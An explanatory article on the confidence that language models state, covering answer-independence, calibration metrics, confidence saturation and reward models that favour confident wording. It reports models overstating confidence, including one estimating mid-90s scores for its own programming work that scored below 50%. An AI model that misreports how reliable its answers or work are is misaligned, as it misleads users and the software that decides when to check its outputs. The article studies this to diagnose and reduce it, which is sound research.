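# Answer-independence and overconfidence in the confidence that language models state

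## What is stated confidence, and what should it depend on?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it. Its writing tends to be fluent whether or not it is true, so researchers and developers often ask the model how sure it is. The reply, in words or numbers, is the model's stated confidence, which research papers call "verbalized confidence". It is usually too high. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) attributes this mainly to answer-independence, meaning that the confidence a model states hardly depends on the answer it has just given. How serious a fault that would be depends on what stated confidence should mean.

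### How a model reports its confidence

An extra instruction in the prompt is enough to get a model to state its confidence. Seo and colleagues told small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to write a short answer and, on the next line, a confidence score. They used five formats: a digit from 0 to 9, a letter from E to A, one of the words "low", "medium" and "high", a decimal between 0 and 1, and a percentage. To compare the formats, they converted every score to a number between 0 and 1. A digit i became i/9, and the letters E to A became 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Because an A counts as only 0.9, a model that gets 95% of a test right and grades itself A every time would count as slightly underconfident, even though A is the top grade.

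*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) instead used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and asked for confidence in a separate request that included the original question and the model's answer. Either way, the answer is already in the text when the model states its confidence, so the model can use the answer but doesn't have to.

Stated confidence is useful in practice because anyone can ask a model for it, whereas companies that sell access to strong models often withhold the token probabilities from which confidence could otherwise be estimated, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Software typically uses the stated number to decide whether to look up more documents, call an external tool, spend more computation or defer the response, according to Kale (2026) in *Future Confidence Distillation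 in Large Language Models*. If the number is always high, the software never takes any of these precautions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people can also trust a precise figure too much, even where confidence is accurate on average.

### The chance of getting the question right and the chance that this answer is right

"How confident are you?" can be a question about two different probabilities:

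P(correct | question)

P(correct | question, answer)

A model's stated confidence can mean the chance that it gets the question right, whatever it ends up answering, or the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) ties the difference to timing. Before a model has answered, it can estimate only the first. Afterwards, it can condition on its answer and any reasoning it wrote before answering.

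One of the trivia questions that Seo and colleagues used for training shows how far apart the two can be: which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing license in 1998? The right answer is Nevada, and California is among the wrong answers that the model produced when they sampled it repeatedly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers "Nevada" in three runs out of four and "California" in the fourth. Suppose also that everything it has learned supports Nevada with probability 0.9 and California with probability 0.1. Its chance of getting the question right is then

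0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

That 70% is the same whichever state it has just named. The chance that the answer is right, however, is 90% if it said Nevada and 10% if it said California. In general, the first probability is an average of the second over the answers the model might give, weighted by how often it gives them:

P(correct | question) = Σₐ P(a | question) × P(correct | question, a)

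This average is the question-level success rate, the right quantity for deciding whether to give the model a question at all. Someone deciding whether to believe the answer "California" needs the probability that this particular answer is correct. Stated confidence is a report about an answer, so it should estimate that probability. It should therefore change when the answer changes, and be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. If Nevada is correct, a model that states 10% confidence for Nevada and 90% for California gives confidence that depends on the answer but misleads the user.

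The literature has names for a similar distinction, but the terms can be confusing. Seo and colleagues use "uncertainty" for what depends on the question alone and "confidence" for what depends on the question and answer together. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also use "confidence" for a specific answer, but they use "uncertainty" for how widely a model's beliefs spread over all possible answers. This spread is different from the success rate, because a model that answers California every time shows no spread in its answers but is always wrong.

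At most one of Nevada and California is right, so the probabilities of the two answers cannot add up to more than 100%. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, describe a pattern reported by earlier researchers, in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and a different answer with 95% on a second run. Those figures cannot both be sound estimates of P(correct | question, answer). Reading them as success rates does not help much, because a model that gives incompatible answers to a question must sometimes get it wrong, which rules out the 100%.

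### How to measure whether the number is any good

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its average stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

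The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into M bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after an audit. It gave its forecasts before the attempts, so they concern the question rather than a finished answer, but calibration is calculated the same way, and there are few enough bins to follow the calculation by hand.

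| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 90.0 |

Weighting each gap by the number of problems gives an ECE of 51.3 points.

Net calibration error (NCE) is the same sum with the signs kept:

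NCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))

Since every answer falls into exactly one bin, NCE equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, which is overconfidence with the sign reversed. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half has an ECE of 20 and an NCE of zero. In the conjecture experiment, confidence is too high in every bin, so the two measures have the same magnitude. Seo and colleagues report the absolute value, |NCE|, which shows the size of the imbalance but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

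The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cₙ in each answer and the outcome yₙ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σₙ (cₙ − yₙ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351 on the conjectures, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

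AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would not change the AUROC. On the conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.714. The model's probabilities were far too high, but it tended to give higher ones to the problems it went on to solve.

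That experiment is a reason not to rely on AUROC alone. The opposite failure, where calibration scores look good but confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, is easier to miss. On SciQ, a set of science questions that the tested models answer with over 90% accuracy, Seo and colleagues measured an ECE of only 4.9 points and a Brier score of 0.052 for Google's Gemma-2-9b-it without any special training. Both scores look excellent, but the AUROC was 50.3%, which is about chance. When nearly every answer is right, uniformly high confidence is close to the accuracy, but it doesn't help a user decide which few answers to check. Finlay and colleagues make the general point that a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated even though its confidence carries no information about where the errors are. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, so the better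 studies tend to report several of these measures together.

### A short history of asking

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to express its uncertainty in words on mathematics tasks. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the results as generally well calibrated, and still reasonable when the tasks changed. Without such training, models tuned to follow instructions are often overconfident or poorly calibrated, according to *Not One Belief* (2026), although better prompts can help.

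Katherine Tian and colleagues studied such prompts in 2023, in models trained on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of their replies. They found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. A plain request for confidence still produced overconfidence, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Around the same time, Miao Xiong and colleagues compared ways of prompting for confidence and of combining several sampled replies, using only the models' outputs. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Xiong's team also found frequent overconfidence, but calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

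### Overconfidence in recent models

Language models are still overconfident on average, though their overconfidence has become uneven. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions right. Their overconfidence depended heavily on difficulty. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. For the narrowest range, they stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%.

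People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. This could be an alternative to answer-independence, but both explanations may also hold, since ignoring the answer is one way for confidence to follow accuracy loosely.

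The best models of early 2026 did well on the 200 private multiple-choice questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105, and Opus 4.6 was if anything underconfident. But five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, which a random guesser would get by stating 25% confidence on every question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest Google models tested. Kale found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still imperfectly calibrated after answering, on factual, logical and mathematical questions.

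Later models differ just as much. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models folders of financial documents to search. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence. The 123 answers come from only 41 questions. The automatic grader also failed some correct answers for their wording, so the true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller. *AgentTime* (2026) found a similar contrast on programming tasks, though there the models estimated their own test scores rather than their probability of being right. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores,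 typically by more than ten points.

Models also tend to overestimate their chances of success before they begin a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated how well it would do on tasks in a computer terminal, GLM-5.2 by 13 to 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. The gap of 51 points on the mathematical conjectures is larger, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose those problems because it rated its chances highly, and choosing this way tends to select problems on which the model's estimates are too high. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two models from the next generation, GPT-6, were also clearly overconfident when they judged whether a text contained fabricated claims.

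Discrimination can fail in strong models too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six of them could pick out the answer written by a teenager. For five of the six, higher stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or associated with being wrong. The models differed consistently in their overall confidence, so a reader could learn more from the stated confidence about which model had produced it than about whether to believe the answer.

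## Does stated confidence change when the answer changes?

Answer-independence is easy to test directly by keeping the question fixed, putting a different answer where the model's own would go, and checking whether the stated confidence changes. Seo and colleagues ran this test on two of the small models they studied, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training either of them.

For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, they had the model produce 30 answers to each question by random sampling and dropped the duplicates. For two multiple-choice sets, MMLU (exam questions from 57 disciplines) and LogiQA (logic puzzles), they used the four options supplied with each question. After each answer they recorded the probability that the model assigned to every possible confidence expression, such as each digit from 0 to 9. These probabilities are more informative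 than the printed digit. If the probability of a 9 fell from 99% to 70%, the model would still usually print 9, but the recorded distribution would change. If stated confidence C ignores the answer, then for any two answers aᵢ and aⱼ to a question q,

P(C | q, aᵢ) ≈ P(C | q, aⱼ)

Seo and colleagues compared the stated confidence for every pair of answers to each question. On all three sets, and for both models, the differences clustered near zero. But confidence changed considerably for a long tail of pairs, so they claim only that stated confidence is "nearly" answer-independent.

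### How much change counts as none?

Their measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). To compare two distributions P and Q, one first averages them into M = ½(P + Q), and then measures how far each lies from that average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c) / M(c)]

The sums run over the possible confidence expressions c. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if they do not overlap. Following earlier work, Seo and colleagues called two distributions similar if their divergence was at most 0.1.

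That threshold is quite generous. Take the question about Mike Tyson's boxing license again, and suppose that a model can only say "high" or "low". After "Nevada" it says "high" with probability 90% and "low" with 10%. After "California" the split is 60/40. The average of the two distributions is 75/25, so

- for Nevada: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.072
- for California: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.054

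Half the sum is 0.063, which is below the 0.1 threshold and so counts as similar. But the model has become four times as likely to say "low". If "high" stands for 0.9 and "low" for 0.1, as in the paper's conversion, average confidence has dropped from 82% to 58%. The second distribution would have to reach roughly 50/50 for the pair to cross the threshold. A user would want to know about a 24-point drop, so a large share of pairs below 0.1 does not by itself show that the answer makes no difference. The concentration of pairs close to zero is better evidence for that.

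The measure can also exaggerate a change because it does not account for the order of the scale. If a model moves all its probability from 9 to 8, the divergence is 0.693, the maximum, although the model's confidence has fallen by only 11 points. Some of the pairs in the long tail may therefore reflect modest changes.

### Right answers against wrong ones

A model should sometimes state equal confidence in two different answers. When Seo and colleagues sampled answers to the Tyson question, the wrong ones included Oregon, Connecticut and California. A model that reliably identified the right answer would give each of these close to zero confidence, so the divergence between its confidence in Oregon and in Connecticut would also be close to zero.

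Such pairs are common because, if one of n different answers is right, only 2/n of the pairs compare a right answer with a wrong one. With four answers, half of all pairs compare two wrong answers, and with ten, 80% do. Much of the pile-up near zero would therefore appear even for an ideal model. Seo and colleagues explain that they chose answers that differed in content, whether or not they were correct, to show that confidence stays the same when the content changes. That fits the definition of answer-independence. But if a model gives the same confidence to two equally poor answers, the test doesn't show whether it ignored both or judged both correctly.

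Seo and colleagues also used letter grades to compare the confidence stated for right and wrong answers, which is a more informative test. The distribution again changed little, with histograms that lean towards the top of the scale in both cases. The untrained models' AUROC was little better than chance, at 50.1% to 52.7% for Gemma and 50.5% to 56.2% for Llama on the three sets. Explicitly telling the models to consider their own answer raised AUROC by at most 3.5 points.

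Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran a similar test on five other open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability that the answer was correct. As a check, they put the model's own answer back in, which changed average confidence by no more than 2.2 points. They then compared the correct answer with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Across 12,540 such pairs, the correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence on average. It received more confidence than the wrong answer in fewer than a third of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%.

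Stated confidence responds only weakly to whether the answer is correct, but it does depend on the answer to some extent. Average confidence was 76% when Kim and Kang supplied a plausible wrong answer, and 18% when they supplied the correct answer to an unrelated question. Part of that gap arises because the questions in the unrelated-answer group were easier. The models themselves answered 77% of them correctly, compared with 24% in the other group, so they were better placed to reject a bad answer. Still, if confidence didn't depend on the answer at all, it could hardly have been as low as 18% on questions the models could mostly answer.

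Wording also affected the models' stated confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative on the list. When Kim and Kang supplied that alternative, the correct answer scored 1.9 points *lower* than the plausible wrong one. The standard form is usually the one the models would have written themselves. Their confidence therefore did depend on the answer, but more on how it was worded than on whether it was correct.

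Low sensitivity also appears in larger models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 123 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question and used GPT-4o to group them by meaning. Their sensitivity score measures how much more confidence differs between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity score for stated confidence averaged 0.03 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.07 on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

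The same reservation about pairs of wrong answers applies to these scores, and a question on which all ten samples agree would add nothing to the score. But Xia and colleagues also applied other confidence measures to the same models and question sets, including P(True), the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is true. P(True) scored 0.18 and 0.25, and it separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.64 on SciQ and 0.80 against 0.66 on PopQA. So the models' output probabilities contain usable information about the particular answer, most of which is missing from the confidence they state.

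### When every score is near the top

A model that always states the top score will show no divergence between any two answers, whether it ignores the answer or evaluates it and then writes 100% anyway. This bunching of scores at the top of the scale is called confidence saturation.

In the preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often models state very high confidence. Seven instruction-tuned models answered 524 TriviaQA questions and stated their confidence as a percentage. The models always chose the most likely next token, without random sampling. Cacioli had predicted that more than 60% of the reports would be at 95% or above. On average across models, 91.7% were, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%.

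All seven models failed a screen for whether their stated confidence carried enough information about individual answers to be usable. The screen counts 50% or above as high confidence, and a model fails if, for example, more than 95% of its reports are on the same side of that threshold. Both models from the answer-swapping test of Seo and colleagues were among the seven. Gemma-2-9b-it never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did somewhat better and had the highest AUROC of the group, 0.683.

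Near-zero divergence is therefore expected for Gemma in particular, whatever the cause. Seo and colleagues used full probabilities, but this helps only a little when a model is so close to the ceiling. If the chance of "low" rises from 1% after one answer to 5% after another, the model is five times as likely to express doubt, but the divergence is only 0.007.

Cacioli thinks the models hold information about their uncertainty that gets lost when they express it as a number. The evidence is that average confidence across the models tracked question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50. However, a model could lower its confidence on hard questions without taking its own answer into account, so this correlation is compatible with answer-independence.

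Saturation also depends on how one asks for confidence. Cacioli tried replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories, but that prompt disrupted the answering itself, and five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Other set-ups have worked better. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) showed Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, a question with a candidate answer and asked only for a percentage, which had an AUROC of 0.791 on TriviaQA. Podolak and Verma got an AUROC of only 0.56 from the larger DeepSeek R1-32B when it answered without reasoning, but 0.80 when they made it write a few hundred tokens of reasoning first. Seo and colleagues asked for short answers with the confidence on the next line, and their diagnosis is best supported for small models used that way.

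### Near-certainty in answers that cannot both be right

Confidence in incompatible answers should not add up to more than 100%, so equal confidence is a problem when the total exceeds that. For example, 50% each for Nevada and California would be reasonable, but 95% each would not.

In one extreme case, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and then, in separate requests, how confident it was in each whole number from one to ten. It stated 100% for eight of the numbers and 80% for the other two. These figures total 960%, although at most one of the answers can be right (the correct answer is three). Because each request covered only one number, the model had no opportunity to make the figures add up to 100%.

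That example is an illustration, but the problem is not limited to a few odd questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open-weight models to rate each of the four options of MMLU questions in turn. For Gemma 3 4B, the percentages had a Brier score of 0.695 over all the options. One can work out from this how much confidence the wrong options must have received:

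1. Right options are a quarter of all those rated, so they can contribute at most 0.25 to the score.
2. The wrong options, three quarters of the total, must contribute at least 0.445. Their average squared confidence is therefore at least 0.445 / 0.75 ≈ 0.59.
3. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so their average confidence is at least 0.59 too.

The three wrong options to a question must therefore have received at least 178% in total, on average. By the same calculation, the wrong options alone total more than 100% for four of the six models, including Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B.

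Incoherent totals like these could also arise when a model does take the answers into account. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that the cause is suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic becomes more inclined to accept a claim merely because it appears in the prompt. Suppose that a model's underlying confidences in a complete set of incompatible answers are coherent, so that they add up to 1, and that suggestibility multiplies each of them by roughly the same factor β. The stated confidences then add up to roughly β, and dividing each one by their total approximately recovers the underlying confidence.

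A model should be more suggestible where it knows less, so its total confidence across the candidate answers should be higher on questions it gets wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, measuring confidence as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct. The average total was higher for questions the model got wrong, although for many of those it was close to zero, as it should be when none of the candidates is right. GPT-4.1 showed the same tendency on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

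Both explanations can account for the Mufti question, since a model that ignores the answer and a model that accepts any answer it reads would both give every answer very high confidence. Cases where confidence varies between equally unsupported answers distinguish the two. One TriviaQA question asks what Carla keeps in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B gave near-certain approval to a gun (the reference answer is a machine gun), a bomb and a jar of pickles, but gave a jar of honey only 12% and a pair of binoculars 1%. A model that ignored the answer could not have produced these differences, and a uniform β doesn't explain why pickles scored so much higher than honey. These are token probabilities, which may well vary more than the confidence the model would have stated.

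### Attention, gradients and a missing answer

The answer-swapping test measures only a model's output, so it cannot distinguish a model that ignores the answer from one whose reports are saturated. Seo and colleagues therefore also examined the computation inside the networks, using two methods that estimate how much each part of the text contributes.

Attention Rollout uses the attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. Every layer of the network has its own matrix W of such weights. The method mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents what a position carries over from its own earlier state, and multiplies the results layer by layer:

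A(l) = 0.5 W(l) + 0.5 I

R(l) = A(l) R(l − 1)

In both models, the score from the confidence to the answer was significantly lower than the score from the confidence to the question. It was also lower than the score from the answer to the question. Seo and colleagues conclude that the models rely less on the answer when they state their confidence.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the answer draws on the question and Attention Rollout passes credit for the answer back to the question. If the confidence position attended only to the answer, and the answer only to the question, in every layer, then after ten layers the method would give about 99% of the credit to the question and 1% to the answer. Yet all the information about the question would have reached the confidence position through the answer. Real networks are not that extreme, but the method still lowers the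 answer's score to some extent. Attention weights also show only where a position draws information from, not whether that information changed the stated confidence.

Integrated Gradients measures influence on the output more directly. One starts from a baseline input x′, moves gradually to the real input x, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each input feature i along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

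Seo and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They found that the answer consistently received less weight than other parts of the prompt, such as the marker at the start of the text. In one example, the ten tokens with the most influence on the untrained Gemma model were formatting markers, labels such as "Confidence", and words from the instructions such as "Provide" and "only". The answer, "Exile", was not among them, but it seems that no word of the question was either.

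This seems to fit a model that writes a habitual score in response to the format better than one that carefully judges the difficulty of the question. But the choice of baseline matters, because the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the real prompt and the output for an empty one. Without an instruction to give a confidence score, the model would be unlikely to give one, so the instructions' high ranking is not surprising. A baseline with the same prompt and a different answer would test more directly whether the answer matters. The evidence from inside networks is also mixed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

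In a last, simpler test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with the same number of meaningless padding tokens. Without the training they later developed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and Mistral-7B-Instruct on LogiQA still put most of their probability on high confidence.

For Llama, this might be defensible as an estimate of how often it gets such questions right, since it answers about 75% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The same defence does not work for Mistral on LogiQA. With its answers in place, its average confidence was about 51 percentage points above its accuracy, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, and high confidence was not justified with or without an answer.

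Padding is an unusual input, though, and a model may give its usual score because it has no better way to respond. The models that Kim and Kang tested did lower their confidence sharply when the answer was plainly of the wrong kind. A model with a strong tendency towards high scores may state a low one only when something in the answer, such as an absurdity, gives it a reason for doubt, and padding contains nothing to evaluate.

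## Would ignoring the answer be enough to make a model overconfident?

Suppose that stated confidence really does ignore the answer, or nearly so. Seo and colleagues go a step further and call this a primary cause of overconfidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Stated confidence stays nearly the same when a different answer to the same question takes the place of the model's own.
2. Confidence in an answer should be the probability that this answer is right, and that probability differs from one answer to another.
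3. So stated confidence is often wrong about the particular answer.
4. So stated confidence is too high on average.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. A stated confidence that doesn't depend on the answer can be too high for some answers and too low for others, and the premises don't imply that the overestimates are larger than the underestimates.

### Errors without a direction

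If confidence is a function c(q) of the question alone, then

overconfidence = average over questions of [c(q) − P(correct | q)]

Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on whether c(q) tends to lie above or below its success rate on each question, regardless of the particular answer it gives. If the two are equal for every question, the model is perfectly calibrated. Finlay and colleagues train one of their two confidence reports towards this target. They sample several answers to a question and reward the model for stating, before it answers, the share that are correct.

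An example with 100 answers, 60 of them right, shows how calibration and attention to the answer can come apart:

| Stated confidence | Average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Always 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 95% if right, 40% if wrong | 73% | 0.19 | 0.066 | 1 |

If 60% of a model's answers are right, it can ignore them and still be perfectly calibrated by always saying 60%, but it would be 35 points overconfident if it always said 95%. The model that says 95% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, but it is still 13 points overconfident on average. Its ECE is higher, at 19 points, because it is also slightly underconfident about its right answers.

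The model that says 95% or 40% has a worse ECE than the one that always says 60%, but its calibration is easy to fix. A developer who noticed the pattern could replace 95% with 100% and 40% with 0%. Replacing the constant 60% with another number would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The cost of ignoring the answer

A model that ignores its answer must give right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Its AUROC within a question is therefore exactly 0.5, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

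The Brier score puts a size on the loss. Take the invented example about Mike Tyson's boxing license, where the model says Nevada three times out of four and California otherwise. If it states its overall success rate of 70% every time, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it states 90% for Nevada and 10% for California, the score is 0.09. The difference is the variance of the answers' probabilities around their average:

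0.75 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.7)² = 0.12

In general, a question-only report loses more by ignoring the answer when a model's possible answers to a question differ more in their chance of being right.

But a model that always picks the most likely next token gives only one answer to each question, so the variance is zero. The question then determines the answer, and confidence based on the question alone could in principle rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly. Even a rough sense of difficulty would separate them fairly well. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly and states those figures as its confidence. It would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.81 without using its answers.

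The untrained Gemma and Llama models that Seo and colleagues tested had AUROCs close to chance. Those AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so ignoring the answer cannot fully explain the models' poor discrimination. The models also failed to separate the questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't. Part of this failure may come from the format, as the same Llama model did better when Cacioli asked it for a percentage.

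### A default of about 92%

A simpler description fits these results, namely that the models state almost the same high number whatever the question. Seo and colleagues report accuracy and the absolute net calibration error, and since the untrained models were overconfident, adding the two recovers their average stated confidence:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Average stated confidence |
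|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | TriviaQA | 70.7% | 21.8 | 92.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | MMLU | 72.2% | 21.0 | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | LogiQA | 52.8% | 39.0 | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 75.0% | 16.6 | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 66.9% | 26.7 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LogiQA | 39.0% | 53.3 | 92.3% |

Accuracy ranges from 39% to 75% across the question sets, but average confidence stays within two points of 92%. Overconfidence therefore differs between the sets almost entirely because accuracy does. The highest possible average confidence is 95%, because the figures combine letter grades, which stop at 90%, with digits, which go up to 100%.

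The same habit explains why Gemma looked nearly calibrated on the easy SciQ questions. After Seo and colleagues trained it to take its answer into account, its AUROC there rose from about chance to 72.6%, but its ECE also rose, from 4.9 to 14.2 points. A model that is right more than 90% of the time cannot be 14 points overconfident, so the trained model must have been underconfident. In practice, as in the invented example, a model can use its answer more without being better calibrated.

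So the argument needs another premise, that something sets the model's default level of confidence above its accuracy. Answer-independence doesn't determine that level or explain why it should depend on the wording of the request. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words and in 80% when it replied with a number.

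### Do reward models favour confident wording?

The leading candidate for the missing premise is a bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of refining language models. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores replies higher when they sound sure, the language model will learn to sound sure.

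Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one is known to be better. They attached a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, even if the reply was the worse of its original pair. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they had without any scores.

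A bias in the reward model need not carry over to the language model, so Leng and colleagues also changed the reward model and looked at the effect. They trained it further with the loss

L = −log σ[R(better, high) − R(better, low)] − log σ[R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)]

where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when high confidence earns more than low confidence on a better reply and less on a worse one. They then trained language models with the original and the corrected reward model, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score.

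When the language models answered without writing out their reasoning, the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE than the original on all six question sets, for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that reward bias can raise stated confidence. On SciQ, Mistral's ECE was 11.2 points with the original reward model and 1.1 with the corrected one, while its accuracy was about 89% with both. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.51. The corrected reward model brought average confidence down to about the model's accuracy, but stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is close to the policy of always saying 60% in the invented example.

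The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary RLHF. Leng and colleagues also trained models with the original reward model and no requests for confidence, and they report that calibration was worse than before RLHF. But their figures are mixed: for Llama's direct answers, ECE fell on four of the six question sets. This makes some sense, because a preference for high confidence scores cannot act on scores that the model never states during training. A broader preference for assertive wording could still have an effect, but its link to a stated percentage is less direct.

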